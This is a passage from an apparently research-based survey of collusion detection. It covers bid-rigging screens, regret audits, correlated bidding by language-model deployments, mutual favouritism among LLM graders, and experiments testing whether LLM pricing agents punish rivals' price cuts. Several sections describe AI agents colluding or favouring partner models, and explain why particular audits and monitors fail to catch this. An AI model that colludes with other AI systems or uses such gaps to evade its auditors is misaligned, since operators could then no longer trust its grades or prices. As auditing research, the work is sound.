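Suppose a builder whose costs are 80 per contract always bids 90 and wins 30 contracts. If it had bid 91, it would have earned 1 more on each contract it still won and lost its profit of 10 on each contract that went to a rival. The higher bid would have earned more overall unless rivals had bid between 90 and 91 on at least three of the 30 contracts. A competitor that keeps winning with no rival bid close behind could therefore have made more money by bidding higher.

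Chassang and colleagues (2022) built a screen on this idea. For every bid in thousands of public auctions, they calculated

(own bid − lowest rival bid) / maximum allowed bid.

The most common value was about 0.02, and values further from it in either direction were less common, with almost none very close to zero. This gap makes sense in a cartel, because the members meant to lose bid well above the chosen winner to avoid winning by accident.

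The screen compares bidders' actual bids with bids that would have earned them more, so it doesn't require an estimate of the competitive price. But it can only show that bids are inconsistent with competition, so someone still has to find out why.

### Combining screens by machine learning

No single screen finds every cartel (OECD column, Competition Policy International, 2023), so it makes sense to use several. Machine learning can set the weight given to each if enough past auctions are known to have been rigged or honest.

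One screen used by Switzerland's competition authority divides the gap between the two lowest bids by the standard deviation of the losing bids. In one rigged auction, the lowest bid was 36,800 below the next, while neighbouring losing bids were 3,561 to 6,141 apart, which gives a value of 4.97. Before any machine learning was used, this screen and others led the authority to investigate six firms, which it later fined.

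In *Machine learning with screens for detecting bid-rigging cartels*, Huber and Imhof (2019) trained programs on screens from Swiss construction auctions. They used three-quarters of 584 auctions to train the programs and the rest to test them, and repeated this with 100 random splits. The programs classified 84% of the test auctions correctly. When they adjusted the programs to make fewer false accusations, missed cartels rose much faster than false accusations fell.

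Every bidder in those rigged auctions belonged to the cartel, which makes the pattern easier to see. When researchers later added five simulated honest bids to each rigged auction, accuracy was 76%. Calculating the screens for every group of three or four bidders raised it to 86%, because some groups contained only cartel members.

Accuracy also depends on where the training data come from. Programs trained on Swiss data and tested on Japanese data, or the reverse, were right 57% to 62% of the time with one method and 82% to 87% with another. *Public procurement cartels* (2026) reports 97% accuracy for a program trained and tested on a single cartel, but 70% to 84% across different countries and types of cartel.

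*Machine Learning for Detecting Collusion and Capacity Withholding in Wholesale Electricity Markets* (Proz and Huber, 2025) studies two Italian cases. The first is a rare test on tacit collusion. In Brindisi in 2016, the owner of three power plants held back electricity from the main market so that the grid operator would have to buy it at short notice at a higher price. A second owner then did the same. The authorities found no explicit communication between the two owners and did not charge them with collusion. In the other case, in Campania in 2010, the owners of four plants had secretly agreed to take turns.

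The programs classified 96% of the Brindisi auctions and 79% of the Campania ones correctly when they used offers from only the suspected plants in the short-notice market. Accuracy rose to about 98% for Brindisi and almost 100% for Campania when they used offers from all plants in the zone. This is surprising, since including plants outside the cartel usually makes the pattern harder to detect. One possible reason is that the second set of samples was much larger, with 428 Campania auctions instead of 37. Another is that the programs may partly have learned to recognise the time of year, because the honest auctions all came from after the collusion had ended and random splits put auctions from the same weeks into both the training and test data. Proz and Huber also warn that their programs may fit these two cases too closely.

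### How often a flag is right

Proz and Huber balanced their data so that half the auctions were collusive. In practice, collusion is likely to be much rarer, so a flag is more likely to be a false positive than it was in their data.

Suppose that 2% of pairs collude, and that a screen catches 90% of them with a false positive rate of 5%. Of 1,000 pairs, 20 collude and the screen flags 18 of them. It also flags 49 of the 980 honest pairs. Only 18 of the 67 flags are right, or about 27%. In general, if a share b of pairs collude, and the screen flags a share c of those and a share f of honest pairs, the share of flags that are right is

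bc / [bc + (1 − b)f].

The table applies this formula to several screens.

| Pairs that collude | Colluding pairs flagged | Honest pairs flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 90% | 5% | 27% |
| 10% | 90% | 5% | 67% |
| 50% | 90% | 5% | 95% |
| 2% | 84% | 16% | 10% |
| 2% | 98% | 2% | 50% |
| 2% | 60% | 1% | 55% |

If the screen were 84% accurate on both colluding and honest pairs, nine out of ten flags would be wrong (fourth row). Even at 98% accuracy, half would be wrong. An authority might still accept a screen that misses many cartels, because cutting the false positive rate to 1% makes the flags twice as reliable (last row) as in the first row.

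Structural screens might help by narrowing the search. In markets where 10% of pairs collude (second row), two-thirds of the pairs flagged by the same behavioural screen would be colluding.

A second behavioural screen helps too, if its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first. Suppose it has the same error rates and an investigator keeps only the pairs that both screens flag. About 16 colluding pairs and 2 or 3 honest ones remain, so 87% of the flags are right. But screens often make the same mistakes. Two honest firms that buy the same raw material, for example, might have both unusually stable prices and correlated bids.

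A figure of 27% may be plenty for opening a file, but it would be a poor basis for a fine. Competition Policy International's *Developments in Cartel Screening* notes that authorities worry particularly about false positives because investigating innocent firms wastes time and resources.

### Auditing one seller's regret

Most of these screens compare several firms, but *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) proposes an audit that needs only one seller's records. The audit treats a seller as non-collusive if it responds almost optimally to the market it faces, whatever the other sellers do.

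The audit measures calibrated regret, which is how much more the seller could have earned by consistently replacing each price it charged with another:

R = max over σ of the average of [u(σ(p)) − u(p)].

Here, u(p) is the profit from price p in a given round, and σ is a rule for replacing prices, such as "charge 0.60 whenever you charged 0.66". If the seller learns well, its regret should approach zero.

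In one of their examples, two sellers would charge about 0.50 and 0.55 under competition, but seller 2 charges 0.66. Seller 1 can recognise buyers who won't pay more than 0.50. It charges them 0.30 and everyone else 0.66. No single fixed price would have earned seller 1 more, so a simpler test that compares its profit with what the best fixed price would have earned would not flag seller 1. But its calibrated regret is positive, because it would have earned more by charging 0.60 instead of 0.66 every time.

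The auditor can't see what other prices would have earned, so it must estimate it. The original method requires the seller to give every price some chance of being chosen in every round. If the seller picks a price with a probability of 10%, the auditor counts each resulting sale ten times. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) drops this requirement. It lets a seller avoid some prices, but assumes those prices would have been as profitable as the data allow, which makes the audit harder to pass.

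The calculation holds the other sellers' prices fixed, so it ignores any price war that a price cut might cause. A seller that keeps its price high to avoid punishment will therefore fail the audit. A Q-learning seller that got stuck on a high price by accident will also fail, as will a seller that is bad at setting prices. The audit can catch both genuine and spurious collusion, but it can't distinguish them. Hartline and colleagues think it is fair to fail incompetent sellers, because good pricing algorithms are easy to obtain.

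A more serious problem is that the auditor may not know the seller's costs. In Hartline and colleagues' simulations, two Q-learning sellers usually settled on prices of 0.60 and 0.65, again above the competitive 0.50 and 0.55. Seller 1's algorithm used its true cost of 0.1, and its estimated regret at that cost was about 0.012. If the auditor assumed a cost of 0.3, the estimate fell to 0.003. With a pass mark of 0.006, the seller would pass without anyone having lied, unless the auditor could rule out the higher cost.

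### Collusion that one bidder's record cannot show

*Collusion with Competitive Marginals* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a kind of collusion that changes only how the bids are related, so no test of a single bidder's prices or bids can detect it.

Suppose two bidders want the same item, the higher bid wins, and the winner pays what it bid. Each is equally likely to bid anything from 0 to 1. If their bids are independent, the seller receives 2/3 on average. If the two always bid the same amount as each other, the seller receives only 1/2. Each bidder's own record looks the same in both cases, with bids spread evenly between 0 and 1. (Taking turns to bid high would backfire. If one always bid high when the other bid low, the seller would receive 3/4.)

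A single bidder's record has the same probability distribution whether or not its bids are linked to someone else's, so any test that uses only that record must flag it equally often in both cases. A test with a false positive rate of 5% would catch 5% of colluders, however much data it had. In the earlier example, where 2% of pairs collude, its flags would be right 2% of the time, no better than choosing pairs at random.

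The proof applies only if the link between the bids changes independently from round to round, because a persistent link leaves a pattern over time in each bidder's own record. Each bidder's own bids must also look competitive, so the proof doesn't cover ordinary cartels, which raise prices, or graders whose mutual leniency raises the grades they give.

Bidders could link their bids by using a secret key to turn public information about each auction into the same random number. They would have to share the key beforehand, which looks much like an explicit agreement, although Xu and colleagues describe the method as needing no communication. Two deployments of one language model might not need a key, because they may respond to the same information in the same way.

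To test this, Xu and colleagues had 20 models from 19 developers bid in simulated auctions. They used three prompts for each model and ran 200 rounds at each of five temperatures, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. They then removed the part of each bid that public features of the auction could explain, and measured the correlation between the remainders.

At a temperature of 0.3, the average correlation was +0.053 between two deployments of the same model (95% confidence interval 0.030 to 0.078) and +0.0001 between different models. At the other four temperatures, the same-model interval included zero. The same-model correlation still clearly fell as temperature rose, from +0.070 at the lowest temperature to about zero at the higher ones. The models were mostly small or old, such as Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, so newer ones could behave differently.

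A correlation of 0.053 is tiny, and it doesn't show that the models responded to each other. Xu and colleagues also show that linked bidding is not an equilibrium, because a bidder that knew the shared signal could earn more by following it less closely. Nothing enforces the pattern, so by the economists' definition it is closer to a shared habit than to tacit collusion, though the seller loses money in either case.

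Regret audits also miss linked bidding, for a different reason. Honest bidders in this model bid imperfectly, so they too have some regret, meaning they could gain by changing their bids. In one set of simulations, this gain was 0.019 when bids were independent and 0.005 when they were almost perfectly linked. An audit lenient enough to pass the honest bidders would therefore pass the linked ones. Xu and colleagues found this in every simulation they ran but have not proved that it always holds.

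### When honest bidders are correlated

Bajari and Ye's test of independence compares two bidders' records. In simulations where honest bids are independent, such a test can detect even a weak link given enough data. Based on Xu and colleagues' estimate of how detection improves with more data, a correlation of 0.053 would take roughly 3,400 rounds to detect half the time.

Bids in real auctions can be strongly correlated. Xu and colleagues examined 77,684 bids from 39 builders over 24 days of auctions on the Ethereum blockchain. Builders are specialist firms that bid to have their block of transactions added to the chain. Even after accounting for public information, the most correlated 5% of builder pairs had correlations above 0.9.

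Many of those pairs were one company legally operating under several names. After Xu and colleagues removed these, 5% of the remaining pairs still had correlations above 0.81. That level fell to 0.50 when they also removed pairs that bid at almost the same time, assuming these shared equipment. A screen with a 5% false positive rate would therefore need a correlation cutoff of 0.50 to 0.81, at least nine times the figure for deployments of one model.

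More data doesn't help, because the correlation among these pairs is real. For a fixed set of 55 pairs, increasing the number of rounds from 100 to 3,000 reduced the correlation expected by chance from 0.15 to 0.03, but the observed correlation fell only from 0.91 to 0.89.

This leaves room for a good deal of undetected collusion. Xu and colleagues estimate that five builders with linked bids could take 4.6% of the sellers' revenue while staying at the lower threshold. The comparison is weak partly because the builders do not use language models, so the auctions can't show how correlated honest AI bidders would be. It is also weak because nobody has confirmed that the remaining pairs were honest. If some were colluding, the true threshold would be lower.

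Xu and colleagues suggest counting independent bidders instead of trying to prove a conspiracy. They use the Herfindahl index, a common measure of concentration that adds up the squares of the bidders' market shares. For one day of data, they measured each bidder's share by how often it held the highest bid. The index was 0.066 when they counted all 40 names separately, equivalent to about 15 equal bidders. When they grouped the names into 23 known operators, it rose to 0.228, equivalent to only about four.

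Correlation is better suited to this task. With a cutoff of 0.80, it identified 23 of 24 pairs known to share an operator and flagged about 5% of the other pairs. The 24 pairs came from only six operators, so accuracy could be quite different elsewhere.

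## What a table of mutual grades can and cannot reveal

When every model in a league grades every other, an auditor can compare how different graders treat the same work and how one grader treats different models. To do this, statisticians treat each grade as a sum of five parts:

s(A,B) = m + a(A) + b(B) + f(A,B) + e.

Here, m is the average grade in the table, a(A) is how much more lenient A is than the average grader, and b(B) is how much better B's work is than average. The term f(A,B) is pair-specific favour, the extra that A gives B in particular, and e is noise. Suppose m is 75, A marks 3 points above the average grader, and B's work is 5 points worse than average. A should then give B about 73. If A gives B an average of 80, the other 7 points are favour, noise or both.

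The formula cannot detect leniency that all graders share. If every grader adds 10 points to everything, m rises by 10 and the other parts stay the same. In *CyclicJudge*, Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026) had five models grade one another. They note that their method has the same limit, because any bias common to the whole panel becomes part of the average.

### Two graders that favour each other

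Suppose models A and B deserve 5 out of 10, and C and D deserve 7. Every grade is honest, except that A and B give each other 7. Without noise, the table looks like this:

| Grader | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| B | 7 | – | 7 | 7 |
| C | 5 | 5 | – | 7 |
| D | 5 | 5 | 7 | – |

To measure A's favour towards B, start with the difference between A's grades of B and C. A's general leniency affects both grades equally, so it cancels out. Then subtract the same difference in D's grades, which removes the gap in quality between B and C:

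[s(A,B) − s(A,C)] − [s(D,B) − s(D,C)] = (7 − 7) − (5 − 7) = 2.

B's favour towards A, calculated in the same way, is also 2. These double differences depend on what caused the high grades:

- **One-sided favour.** If B gives A an honest 5, A's double difference is still 2 but B's is 0.
- **Shared error.** A and B may have the same bad habit and not recognise it as one, while C and D mark it down. Both double differences are then 2, just as they are under collusion.
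- **Leniency by everyone.** If all four graders add 2 points to honest grades, every double difference is 0. Only anchor items, which are pieces of work whose correct grade is known independently of the graders, would reveal the leniency.

Detecting favouritism requires comparing different judges' grades for the same family, as well as each judge's grades for different families. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, had judges from four model families choose between answers written by models from those families. They first compared each judge's support for its own family with its support for the others. By this measure, Qwen favoured its own family by 16 percentage points and Yi showed no favouritism. But the measure mostly reflected which family wrote better answers, and its correlation with ability was 0.95. When they compared how different judges treated the same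 family's answers, Qwen and Yi each favoured their own family by 7.6 points.

Even with both comparisons, the table above has more than one explanation. Suppose all four models deserve 5, A and B add 2 points to every grade they give, and C and D correctly give A and B 5 but give each other 7. Every number in the table would be the same, but C and D would be the pair with a deal. Or it may be that no model favours another, and A and B are poor graders that give 7 to everything.

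Adding a fifth model, E, would help. Suppose E also deserves 5, and C and D give it 5. If A and B give it 5 as well, they are not giving 7 to everything, so their high grades for each other need another explanation. The auditor can also ask an expert to grade some of the work. This should include work by A and B, because two graders that inflate only each other's grades would probably grade other models' work accurately.

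Larger tables usually make unusual pairs easier to spot, provided that most graders are honest. Rabinovitz and colleagues make the same assumption about conference reviewers, because a ring that includes most of the pool also determines what looks normal.

### Measuring whether favours are returned

The psychologists David Kenny and Larry La Voie developed the social relations model in the late 1970s for groups in which every member rates every other, a design called a round robin. The model can measure how much members return each other's favourable ratings across the whole table. Nobody rates themselves, so the diagonal cells are empty and ordinary analysis of variance doesn't quite work. Warner, Kenny and Stoto described a modified version in 1979, and *Round robin analysis of variance* (Warner, 1980) provided a program for it.

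The model splits ratings into the same parts as the formula above. It then calculates the dyadic covariance, which measures whether f(A,B) and f(B,A) tend to be high or low together. Kenny's example is whether James especially likes John if John especially likes James. Dividing the covariance by the variance of f gives a correlation between −1 and 1.

Kenny's *Mathematics of the SRM* gives a table of ratings among six people. The highest rating is the 9 that F gives E, which is 2.9 points more than expected after allowing for F's generosity as a rater and E's popularity. E does not reciprocate, giving F a 3, which is 0.9 points less than expected. Across all 15 pairs, the dyadic correlation is about −0.29.

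People who rate one another do not always return favourable ratings. In an example from *Methods and Software for the Multilevel Social Relations Model* (2019), members of small groups rated one another's leadership, and the dyadic correlation was −0.01 with a standard error of 0.10.

The social relations model separately measures whether generous raters receive high ratings themselves. In the league run by Margalit and colleagues, more generous models tended to receive lower average grades from their peers (a correlation of −0.69), though with only 12 models this may not hold more generally. Where weak models are generous to everyone, the social relations model does not count their high grades for each other as favour.

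A single table cannot separate favour from noise. Kenny's solution is to measure everything at least twice, since only a real favour should recur. Small tables also produce odd estimates. For example, if graders barely differ in leniency, the estimated variance of their leniency will be negative about half the time, although a true variance cannot be negative.

### A false sign of favour in the League of LLMs

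The programming grades in the League of LLMs show how the method can mislead. The dyadic correlation is about 0.33, though with only eight models this could be chance. Claude graded Qwen 5 points higher than the statistical model predicts, and Qwen graded Claude 7 points higher. This looks like an exchange of favours, although the graders probably never saw each other's grades.

The narrow range of grades that Claude and Qwen both used better explains why each seemed to favour the other. Qwen's averages ran from 73 to 88, while DeepSeek-R1's ran from 41 to 85. A grader with a narrow range marks weak work too high compared with strong work. The social relations model assumes that a grader is equally lenient towards good and bad work, so it counts the extra marks for weak work as favour. Claude and Qwen wrote the weakest programs, so the model counted the extra marks they gave each other as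 mutual favour.

We can check this by plotting Claude's grades of the other six models against the average grade each received. A straight line through those points predicts that Claude would give Qwen about 67, and it gave 67. The same method predicts that Qwen would give Claude about 74, and it gave 73. Given the narrow range of grades each model gives, neither gave the other an unusually high grade.

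In a similar case from the study by Zhu and colleagues, Qwen 2.5 7B gave all five models, including itself, average grades between 7.87 and 8.02 out of 10 on a test of general conversation. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the same models average grades from 5.99 to 8.68. Llama 3.3 70B also used a fairly narrow range. With GPT-5.2 as the comparison grader and Claude as the comparison model, Qwen's double difference towards Llama is 0.92 and Llama's towards Qwen is 1.15. These figures would look like mutual favour to an auditor who had not noticed how little Qwen's grades varied.

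Narrow grade ranges can also make judges seem to prefer their own work. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026), ten models chose sets of ideas for a story from a fixed list, then graded their own and one another's choices from 1 to 7. Because the models wrote nothing, no judge could recognise its own prose. When the analysis allowed for strictness and quality, the judges still seemed to give their own choices an extra 0.18 points. But two judges had each used just two adjacent scores for at least 81% of their grades, and excluding those judges reduced the extra to 0.003 points.

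### Play Favorites and reference scores

Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, use a regression that allows for differences in range as well as in strictness. In simplified form, it is

grade = α + δ + βS + γ (if the work is the grader's own) + λ (if it comes from another model in the grader's family) + e.

S is a reference score from someone outside the group, such as a human expert. The constant α is the same for every grader, while δ measures each grader's general leniency. The slope β measures how closely a grader's marks follow the reference. A grader that gives nearly the same mark to everything has a slope near zero. The full version also allows for differences between criteria such as completeness and conciseness.

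In one illustration, β is 0.8, γ is 0.25, and α and δ are zero. If the grader's own answer and another model's answer both have a reference score of 0.5, the grader gives its own 0.65 and the other 0.40. If the grader's answers were worse than the other model's, the bias could hide the gap in quality and make the grader look fair, so an auditor without reference scores might miss the bias.

The study applied the regression to nine models' answers to 596 prompts, and three trained people scored every answer. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave their own answers higher grades than the human scores justified, and GPT and Claude models also favoured other models in their families. Llama 3 8B graded its own answers unusually harshly. The biases were small, but so were the differences between models. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet differed by about 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, and their self-bias was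 about as large.

An auditor could adapt this method to look for collusion by replacing the family term with a term for each suspected pair. In the worked example, expert scores of 5 for A and B and 7 for C and D would identify A and B as the pair to investigate. The auditor would still need A and B to grade other weak models, because otherwise the regression could not distinguish favour from a low slope.

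The results depend on what the reference measures. If a grader scores long answers higher than people do, it may seem to favour the models that write them. If two graders miss the same faults and the experts notice them, the shared error still looks like mutual favour. Human scores are also noisy. The three people in this study all gave the same score 81% of the time, but after correction for chance, their agreement was only 0.28 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

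Spiliopoulou and colleagues got similar results when they replaced the human scores with scores from judges in a model family they had left out of the analysis. This makes the method cheaper, but an auditor should not rely on it if all the judges might be lenient, because the reference scores would then be too high as well.

### Rasch models

A regression on raw grades treats every step on the scale as equal, but moving from 9 to 10 may take a much larger improvement than moving from 5 to 6. Many-facet Rasch models, which come from educational testing, estimate each step separately. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, used them to compare nine language models with people who had rated how hateful social media comments were. In grading terms, their formula is

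log(P₈/P₇) = quality of the work − difficulty of the criterion − strictness of the grader − threshold for an 8.

P₈ and P₇ are the probabilities that the grader gives an 8 or a 7. Every other pair of neighbouring grades has a similar equation. For example, if an average grader is equally likely to give a piece of work an 8 or a 7, a grader one unit stricter that gives it one of those two grades will choose the 8 only 27% of the time.

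In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) studied 12 language models that graded 977 Brazilian school essays from 0 to 1,000. The most lenient model averaged 30 points above the human scores, and the strictest averaged 189 below. Yet every model's scores had a correlation with the human scores between 0.47 and 0.56. A correlation doesn't change if a grader adds the same number of points to every grade, so it cannot measure leniency.

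Adjusting each grader's average with 30 human-graded anchor essays cut the typical error from 191 points to 162, but using 100 essays cut it only to 160. The adjustment removed general strictness but not disagreements about particular essays. If the graders in a league marked one another's work, favour between particular pairs would be among those disagreements, so the adjustment would not remove it.

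The usual Rasch model doesn't measure favouritism. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) points out that such models typically assume a grader is equally strict with everyone and remains so over time. A grader breaks the first assumption if it is lenient towards one partner, and the second if it punishes a partner for a harsh grade. An auditor can look for grades that fit the model badly, or add terms for particular pairs and dates. But a poor fit can have many other causes, including a badly designed scale.

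### Why agreement can be misleading

Operators often check a grader by counting how often it agrees with people or with other graders. Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024), in *Judging the Judges*, tested this with 13 judges that marked nine models' answers to trivia questions as correct or incorrect. The judges had the right answers in front of them, and people agreed almost perfectly about the marking. Even so, some judges that agreed with people more than 90% of the time gave scores that differed from the human scores by more than 10 points. (For a single set of answers, the gap can't exceed the share of disagreements, so the agreement figures were presumably averages over several models.)

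The gap between the score a judge reports and the true score depends on the direction of the judge's mistakes. Suppose 80 of 100 answers are correct, and two judges each get 10 verdicts wrong, so both agree with an expert 90% of the time. The first judge accepts five wrong answers and rejects five correct ones, so it still reports the right score of 80. The second accepts ten wrong answers and reports 90.

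Thakur and colleagues recommend Scott's pi, which corrects for agreement by chance. In this example, it is 0.69 for the accurate judge and 0.61 for the lenient one. In their study, judges with a pi above 0.80 gave scores within about 5 points of the human ones. But pi does not show whether a judge is too lenient or too strict, so an auditor should count wrong acceptances and wrong rejections separately.

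Agreement between judges can also rise when they have less information. *AgentJudgeBench* (2026) reports that pairs of judges agreed on 79.1% of verdicts when they had reference answers and 92.6% when they did not, and attributes the higher figure to a narrower range of verdicts rather than real consensus. An auditor who treated unusually high agreement as a sign of collusion would have been more suspicious of the judges when they lacked reference answers.

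### Six possible signs of collusion

Every pattern that might indicate collusion has at least one innocent explanation. The table lists six of these patterns, each with a check that can help distinguish collusion from the innocent explanation.

| Sign | Why collusion might cause it | What else might cause it | A useful check |
|---|---|---|---|
| High grades on anchor items | Partners inflate each other's grades | General leniency, one-sided favour or shared errors | Compare anchor items written by the partner with others |
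| A narrow range of grades | Weak partners get the same grades as strong outsiders | Poor graders, a vague rubric or work of similar quality | See how they grade weak outsiders |
| Returned favours | Each partner repays the other | Similar style, shared errors or narrow ranges | Give each grader its own slope |
| A low grade soon after a harsh one | One partner punishes the other | Worse work, a model update or mild reciprocity | See whether other graders lowered their grades too |
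| A change when stakes or anonymity change | The deal stops paying, or partners can't identify each other | Concern for a peer, or a reaction to names and labels | See whether grades for outsiders change too |
| Correlated errors | Members of a ring approve the same faulty work | Similar training or difficult questions | See whether they miss the same faults in outsiders' work |

Variation in grades is harder to interpret than variation in prices. In the worked example, A gives everyone 7, so the deal makes A's row less varied. But B's column becomes more varied, because B receives 7 from A and 5 from C and D. Rabinovitz and colleagues look for this wider spread in reviewers' scores. An auditor should therefore look for a narrow range in the grades a model gives and a wide range in those it receives. A poor grader that gives everything 7 would produce both patterns without any deal.

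Shared mistakes can look like returned favours even when two models differ in ability. If model A answers 80% of questions correctly, model B answers 60% correctly, and they give the same answer to 65%, each will give the other a grade of 65% when it uses its own answers as the key. That grade is 5 points too high for B and 15 points too low for A. Kim and colleagues found this pattern in real models, where judges overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves and underestimated that of stronger ones.

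An auditor can separate some shared errors from favour by comparing how a grader treats the same fault in different models' code. If A overlooks an unsafe way of storing passwords in B's code but marks down a stranger's code for it, A can recognise the fault. If A overlooks it everywhere, a shared blind spot is more likely. Comparing the graders' verdicts will not always expose that blind spot because, as *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) explains, shared errors that are consistent with one another produce no contradictions.

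Detecting a delayed response requires dated records, because a table of averages loses the order of events. Suppose B usually gives A 90, gives it 75 in week five, and then receives a lower grade from A in week six. A could be punishing B. But if B's developer updated it in week five, the new version might grade more strictly and also write worse code, so A's lower grade could be honest. Sunkavalli found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded essays 133 points lower, out of 1,000, than version 4.5 did. Having the old and new versions grade the same 20 anchor essays was enough to reliably detect four of the five version changes in the study. A smaller shift of 19 points needed about 100 essays.

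The effect of hiding names is also hard to interpret, because names and labels can change grades even without collusion. In a second experiment, Chae and colleagues told judges that a set of story ideas was either "your own selection" or another language model's work, and some of these labels were false. The judges gave an average of about 4.9 out of 7 to work labelled as their own and 4.5 to work labelled as another model's, whoever had chosen it. Margalit and colleagues found that revealing names raised some models' grades and lowered others'. If hiding names ends A's leniency towards B, the leniency may have come from collusion or from A's bias in favour of B.

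An auditor may learn more from changes in stakes by measuring returned favours instead of average grades. *Dyadic Reciprocity as a Function of Covariates* (2020) extends the social relations model so that the strength of reciprocity can depend on another variable, such as whether a place in the league is at risk. General leniency might raise every grade when the stakes are high, but it would not by itself strengthen the link between f(A,B) and f(B,A). Two models that each protect a struggling peer could still strengthen that link.

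### How many grades an auditor needs

A large league contains many pairs, so some will look suspicious by chance. Fourteen graders form 91 pairs. If all the graders are honest and an auditor tests each pair at the 5% level, about 4.6 pairs will fail on average. If the tests are independent, the chance that at least one pair fails is 99%.

The Bonferroni correction, the simplest, divides 5% by the number of tests, so each pair must pass a threshold of about 0.055%, which takes more data. Suppose the noise in each grade has a standard deviation of 1.5 points on a ten-point scale, and A favours B by 1 point. The auditor needs about 71 grades in each of the four cells to have an 80% chance of detecting this from the double difference with C and D at the 5% level, or 167 with the correction. Using all 12 other models for comparison reduces the corrected figure to about 49 per cell, which is still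 more than the 35 in the League of LLMs.

The auditor can also require favour in both directions. If they test each direction at 5% and chance affects the two independently, about 0.2 of the 91 pairs would fail both tests on average. Requiring both removes much of the noise and most one-sided favour, but not shared errors or narrow ranges, since those often affect both graders.

Sunkavalli's study shows why it matters to correct for the number of pairs compared. The 12 graders formed 66 pairs, and adjusting for strictness seemed to reverse the ranking of 16 of them. Sunkavalli then randomly shuffled the strictness adjustments many times to see how large a reversal chance could produce in any of the 66 pairs. The largest real reversal was 0.029, well below the 0.107 threshold from the shuffles, so none of the 16 was convincing.

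Ten grades of the same answer contain less information than one grade for each of ten different answers, because graders often make the same mistake. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) repeatedly compared two sets of answers using 100 examples and ten judges. In up to 28% of these comparisons, the difference was statistically significant only if all 1,000 votes were treated as independent.

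If the records are long enough, an auditor can use the first half to choose a few suspicious pairs and the second half to test only those. With five pairs instead of 91, chance would produce about 0.25 false flags at the 5% level instead of 4.6. The second half should contain different pieces of work, because evaluators grading the same work again could repeat the mistakes they share.

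## Tests beyond the grades: forced deviations, planted faults and reading the graders' messages

When two graders collude successfully, neither grades the other strictly, so their records never show how either would respond to a strict grade. An operator who can experiment can choose when one grader turns strict and keep everything else the same. Otherwise, the operator has to wait for a strict grade and then work out whether a model update or a change in the work caused it.

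### Cheating in a copied market

*Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (Tran and Yu, 2026) builds an audit around this kind of experiment, using the pricing market in which Calvano and colleagues had forced Q-learning sellers to cut their prices. Language models are harder to test this way because their answers vary at random, so a rival that lowers its price after a forced cut might have done so anyway.

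Tran and Yu therefore save the market partway through a run and copy it, along with each seller's history and notes. In the copy, they replace one seller's price with a lower one for a single round. Both versions then continue with the same random draws, so later differences between them should come from the price cut. One round later, they measure

response = (rival's price in the original − rival's price in the copy) / size of the cut.

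Suppose both sellers charge 1.81, and one cuts its price to 1.63 in the copy. If the rival then charges 1.63 in the copy but 1.81 in the original, the rival's response is 0.18/0.18 = 1, which means it fully matched the cut.

To check the method, they also made copies without forcing any model to cheat. When they ran a model on their own computers, the copies gave the same answers as the originals 94–98% of the time. For an OpenAI model accessed over the internet, the figure was only 23–45%, because OpenAI does not guarantee repeatable answers. The mismatches make the estimates noisier but do not bias them.

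When one seller cuts its price, a rival would normally respond even if it weren't punishing the cut, because the price that would earn the rival the most that round also falls. A rival that ignores the future would follow about 29–44% of the cut. Tran and Yu look for a larger response than this, and for evidence that the cut leaves the seller who made it worse off.

The audit has three other parts:

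- **Placebos** are agents that cannot be colluding, such as a seller whose instructions say that only the current round's profit counts. If placebos charge high prices too, the prices need another explanation.
- **Changes of unit** multiply every price and cost by ten. Any equilibrium, collusive or not, scales up with the money. A seller whose prices don't scale is probably following a fixed rule.
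- **Positive controls** are agents that do punish, which the audit ought to catch.

The audit flagged the Q-learners, which responded to a rival's price cut by cutting their own prices 1.3 times as much, making the rival's cut unprofitable. As in earlier experiments, they also cut their prices after a rival raised its own, so they were not responding to undercutting alone. The audit also flagged language models told to hold the monopoly price and punish cuts, which responded with cuts 1.72 times as large as the rival's.

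In a second market, traders with private information could earn more by all placing smaller orders. As a positive control, Tran and Yu instructed them to punish anyone who ordered too much. The audit detected the punishment when traders could see one another's orders. The control failed when traders saw only the total, which included random orders from outsiders. They often punished when nobody had cheated and did not clearly respond when somebody had. Graders that see only an average of many grades could have the same problem, so a negative result would be weak evidence that they were not trying to collude.

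### Equal profits with and without enforcement

Tran and Yu then studied what a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, learns from different rivals. After training it, they paired it with a copy of itself. The table shows one training run for each kind of rival, with profits as a multiple of the competitive level.

| Rival during training | Profit with its copy | Response to a 10% cut | Does the cut pay? |
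|---|---|---|---|
| A copy of itself | 1.05 | 0.00 | No |
| One that copied its last price | 1.50 | 0.00 | Yes |
| One that often undercut it | 1.49 | 1.00 | No |

The model trained against a rival that copied its last price learned to keep its own price high, because the rival matched every cut. It did not learn to punish a rival's cuts, and two such models keep prices high only because neither tries undercutting the other. The model trained against a rival that often undercut it learned to match price cuts, so two models like it can enforce the same high prices.

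Both pairs charged twice their cost in nearly every round, so nobody could tell them apart by their prices or profits. A statistical test of whether each seller follows its rival's last price would not help either, because the prices hardly ever changed.

An unprofitable price cut is not enough to prove enforcement. The model that trained against itself already set prices close to competitive, so a cut lost money even without any response. It had learned to add 0.50 to its cost, which became clear when Tran and Yu multiplied the money amounts by ten. It still added about 0.50, although the competitive markup had risen to 4.73.

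Enforcement was also fragile. Only four of nine training runs against the cheating rival produced pairs that enforced high prices, two of them narrowly. Price cuts of up to 5% were still profitable, while cuts of 20% were not.

Models that had prompts but no such training rarely punished. Of nine that set prices, only GPT-5.2 did so by Tran and Yu's standard. It matched a 10% price cut in full, whereas a seller that does not punish would match about 37% of it. Even this evidence is partial, because it was unclear whether the cut made or lost money, and GPT-5.2 reached cartel-like prices in only two of eight sessions. Qwen3-32B also seemed to punish, but so did its placebo version, which had no reason to care about future rounds.

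### A harsh grade in a copied league

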